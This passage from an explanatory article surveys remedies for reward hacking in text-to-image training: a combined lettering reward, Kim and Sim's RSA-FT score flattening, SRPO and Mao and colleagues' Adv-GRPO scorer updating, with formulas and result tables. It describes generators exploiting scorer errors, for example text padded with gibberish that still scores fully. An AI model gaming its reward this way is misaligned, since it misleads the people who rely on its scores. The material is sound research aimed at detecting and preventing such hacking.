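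$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{exact}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{partial}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{recall}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the requested text appears exactly and 0 otherwise. The second measures how similar the requested and rendered strings are, and the third is the share of requested words that appear. If the prompt asks for "Grand Opening" and the image shows "Grand Openning", the terms are 0, about 0.96 and 0.5, and the combined score is roughly 0.39.

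The generator can exploit errors in the VLM that reads the letters, though not the string comparison itself. The formula also has no term for extra text, so a sign with the right words surrounded by gibberish gets the full score. This reward therefore needs to be combined with another that penalizes gibberish. Black and colleagues' JPEG experiment shows the limit of program checks in general, since the animals disappeared from the images even though a computer measured file size perfectly.

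After training on the combined reward, including the lettering reward, Ideogram 4 had a win rate against the original model of 55.3% according to Gemini and 62.3% according to GPT-5.4. Training without the checklists, on just Arena's preference scorer and the lettering reward, had given 26.6% and 28.5%. Arena's human voters also slightly preferred the model trained on the combined reward, raising its rating from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Because they voted on whole pictures, their votes can't show how much the lettering contributed to the improvement.

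Mao and colleagues combined an automatic lettering reward with the CLIP similarity between each image and a good reference image for the same prompt. The lettering score was 0.91, the same as under Flow-GRPO with the lettering reward alone. Twelve experienced raters compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the look of the combined version to the lettering-only version 85.3% of the time. They found the combined version slightly less attractive than the original Stable Diffusion 3, but thought it fit the prompt better in 77.6% of comparisons.

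### Flattening the score

The remedies so far add new rewards or find better weights for them. Kim and Sim instead change how training uses an existing scorer. They treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, in which the generator finds images whose high scores depend on small details. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's score with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta,c) \approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert},\,c\right).$$

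The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small step, the flattened score $\tilde r$ is about $r-\rho\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert$, so images where the score is steep lose the most. Suppose one image scores 0.30 with a gradient norm of 4, and another scores 0.29 with a gradient norm of 1. With $\rho=0.01$, their flattened scores are 0.26 and 0.28, so the second image now ranks higher.

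RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, makes an image with the shifted weights, and shifts that image as well. It then uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. The method doesn't require retraining the scorer, but it does require the scorer's gradients, so Kim and Sim tested it only with reward-gradient training.

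The evidence for this idea comes from tracking a generator during training on HPSv2 and measuring how far its images' scores dropped under the shift. Larger drops went with lower PickScore (correlation −0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations alone don't show that steepness causes hacking. If the score becomes steeper and the pictures get worse as training goes on, the two will correlate even if neither causes the other.

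The training results are more convincing. The table shows results for two generators trained using DRTune, with HPSv2 as the reward. Scores in the HPSv2 column are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, original | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| SDXL, DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| SDXL, DRTune with RSA-FT | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
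| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

RSA-FT raised the training score and both held-out scores, so it did more than slow training down, which would have lowered the training score. On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training had pushed PickScore slightly below the original model's, and RSA-FT brought it back. But these gains could also come from better optimisation in general rather than from less reward hacking. RSA-FT didn't reliably keep the generator closer to the original model. The Fréchet distance from the original model's images fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

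Flattening should work best against scores that depend on tiny pixel patterns. A preference for saturated colour is a broad slope in the score, so a small change to the image barely lowers it. If $\rho$ is the length of the change to the whole image, as in the formula, a value of 0.01 spread over the 786,432 numbers of a 512-pixel image moves each by an average of about 0.003 of a brightness level. A shift that small could remove only extremely narrow peaks in the score. Kim and Sim's sample images have fewer distorted letters and body parts, but it isn't clear why, because such faults are much larger than the shift.

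Seventeen people also compared the images. Kim and Sim say this study is too small for firm conclusions and treat it as supporting evidence, so the main evidence for RSA-FT is its PickScore and ImageReward scores.

SRPO, a 2025 method that also adjusts the score, uses positive and negative prompts, according to Mao and colleagues. If the reward is an image's score with a positive phrase in the prompt minus its score with a negative one, any error that is the same in both cancels. For example, if saturated colour adds 0.03 to the score whatever the prompt, it adds nothing to the difference. If it adds 0.03 with the positive phrase but 0.01 with the negative one, 0.02 remains for training to exploit. A report that a method produced no visible hacking is therefore only as reliable as the search for it, and a bias tied to the positive phrase would be the first thing to look for.

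### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed scorer never learns from the images that exploit it. Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, keeps training PickScore alongside the generator. They made eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, another generator, and noticed that PickScore often gave good reference images low scores. When the generator's average score passes that of the references, they take this as a warning of reward hacking and update the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to minimise

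$$-\log R(x_{\text{ref}}) - \log\big(1-R(x_{\text{gen}})\big),$$

averaged over both sets of images. The update raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated ones. If the generator has been earning points through odd textures that the references lack, those textures now cost points.

Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and up from 21.70 for the original Stable Diffusion 3. But raters preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. Twelve raters and 100 prompts give 1,200 votes per comparison, and even if those carried only as much information as 100 independent votes, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Most tests of remedies don't have people compare two generators with nearly equal reward, as this one did. The result shows that image quality can differ clearly between generators with nearly the same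 PickScore.

Adv-GRPO did not remove the problem. In 72.6% of comparisons, people preferred its look to the original generator's, but they rated its image quality lower. The Flow-GRPO run it was compared with also had no KL penalty. Mao and colleagues tried a penalty in another run, but that run reached a PickScore of only 21.84, so it doesn't show how a well-chosen penalty would compare at a PickScore of 22.8.

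The reference images could explain part of the gain, because Adv-GRPO had them and Flow-GRPO did not. Mao and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3 directly on reference images, without a reward. This gave a PickScore of 21.60 and a lettering score of 0.68, both lower than Adv-GRPO's.

A further experiment replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text or preference labels. A small network added to the frozen DINOv2 learned to tell reference images from generated ones, using features of both the whole image and random patches. People preferred the new generator to the original on aesthetics, fit to the prompt and quality, with a win rate of 72.4% on aesthetics. It won 93.5% of quality comparisons against the Flow-GRPO generator trained on PickScore, and more than 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality against a generator trained directly on the references.

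The narrower scores rose less. PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90, and the lettering score from 0.59 to 0.69. Training with a dedicated lettering reward brought that score to 0.91, so a developer who mainly needs accurate lettering would still want one.

In this approach, the reference images, rather than the scorer, define what counts as a good picture. If Qwen-Image's pictures share a fault, the updated scorer is not trained to penalise it. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the generator took on those styles.
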